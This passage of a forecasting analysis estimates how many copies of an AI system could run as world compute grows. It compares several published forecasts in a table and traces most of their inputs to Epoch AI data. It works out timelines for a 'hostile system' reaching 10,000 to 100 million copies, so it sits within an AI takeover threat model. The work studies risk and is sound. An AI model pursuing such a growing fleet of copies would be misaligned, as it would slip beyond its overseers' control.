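Some people expect AI that can do all remote work to be ten years away or more, partly because they think AI gets slower and more expensive as its tasks become longer and more varied. But if the world's compute grows 1.7-fold a year, it will be about 190 times larger in ten years. Even if software stopped improving, each copy could then need 190 times as much compute as a GPT-5-level copy, and a system with the same share of the world's compute would still start with 70,000 copies. Forecasters who expect slow progress and also argue that scarce compute will limit the number of copies must therefore assume that compute per copy rises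 more than 190-fold.

### The forecasts side by side

Each row uses the forecaster's own numbers where there are any and the central case's numbers elsewhere.

| Forecast | N₀ | g | N* = 10,000 | N* = 1 million | N* = 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 70,000 | 7.5 | Already passed | 1.3 years | 3.6 years |
| AI 2027, end of 2027 | 82,000 | 29 | Already passed | 0.7 years | 2.1 years |
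| Li and Bye, best models | 42,000 to 210,000 | 7.5 (central) | Already passed | 1.6 to 0.8 years | 3.9 to 3.1 years |
| Li and Bye, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.4 million | 7.5 (central) | Already passed | Already passed | 1.9 years |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | 70,000 (central) | 25 | Already passed | 0.8 years | 2.3 years |
| Tenfold growth from 1,000 copies | 1,000 | 10 | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years |
| Spending of $1 trillion in 2027 | 70,000 (central) | 6 | Already passed | 1.5 years | 4.1 years |
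| AI 2027's chip growth after 2027 | 70,000 (central) | 5.1 | Already passed | 1.6 years | 4.5 years |

### One institute behind most of the numbers

The rows agree more closely than independent forecasts would, partly because several borrow the central case's starting count or growth factor. The underlying data also overlap. Epoch AI supplied the starting count (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025, *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*), the growth of the fleet and the October projection. Dean takes the yearly improvement in chips from Epoch AI and checks the companies' holdings against Epoch AI's estimates. The threefold gain in software comes from Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, who relied on Epoch AI's benchmark tests.

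Dean's forecast of chip production is the most independent part, because it rests on what the chip maker TSMC and the memory maker SK Hynix have said about expanding their output. Li and Bye also work from memory supply, and both conclude that it limits how many chips the industry can make. This gives some support to the hardware side, but the software side has no comparable second source.

An error in Epoch AI's chip data would affect nearly every row. If the stock of chips were 30 per cent smaller than Epoch AI estimates and the hostile system's holdings shrank in proportion, the central estimate of the wait would be about two months longer. If the stock were growing 1.9-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, g would be 5.7, and the wait for 100 million copies would rise from 3.6 years to 4.2.
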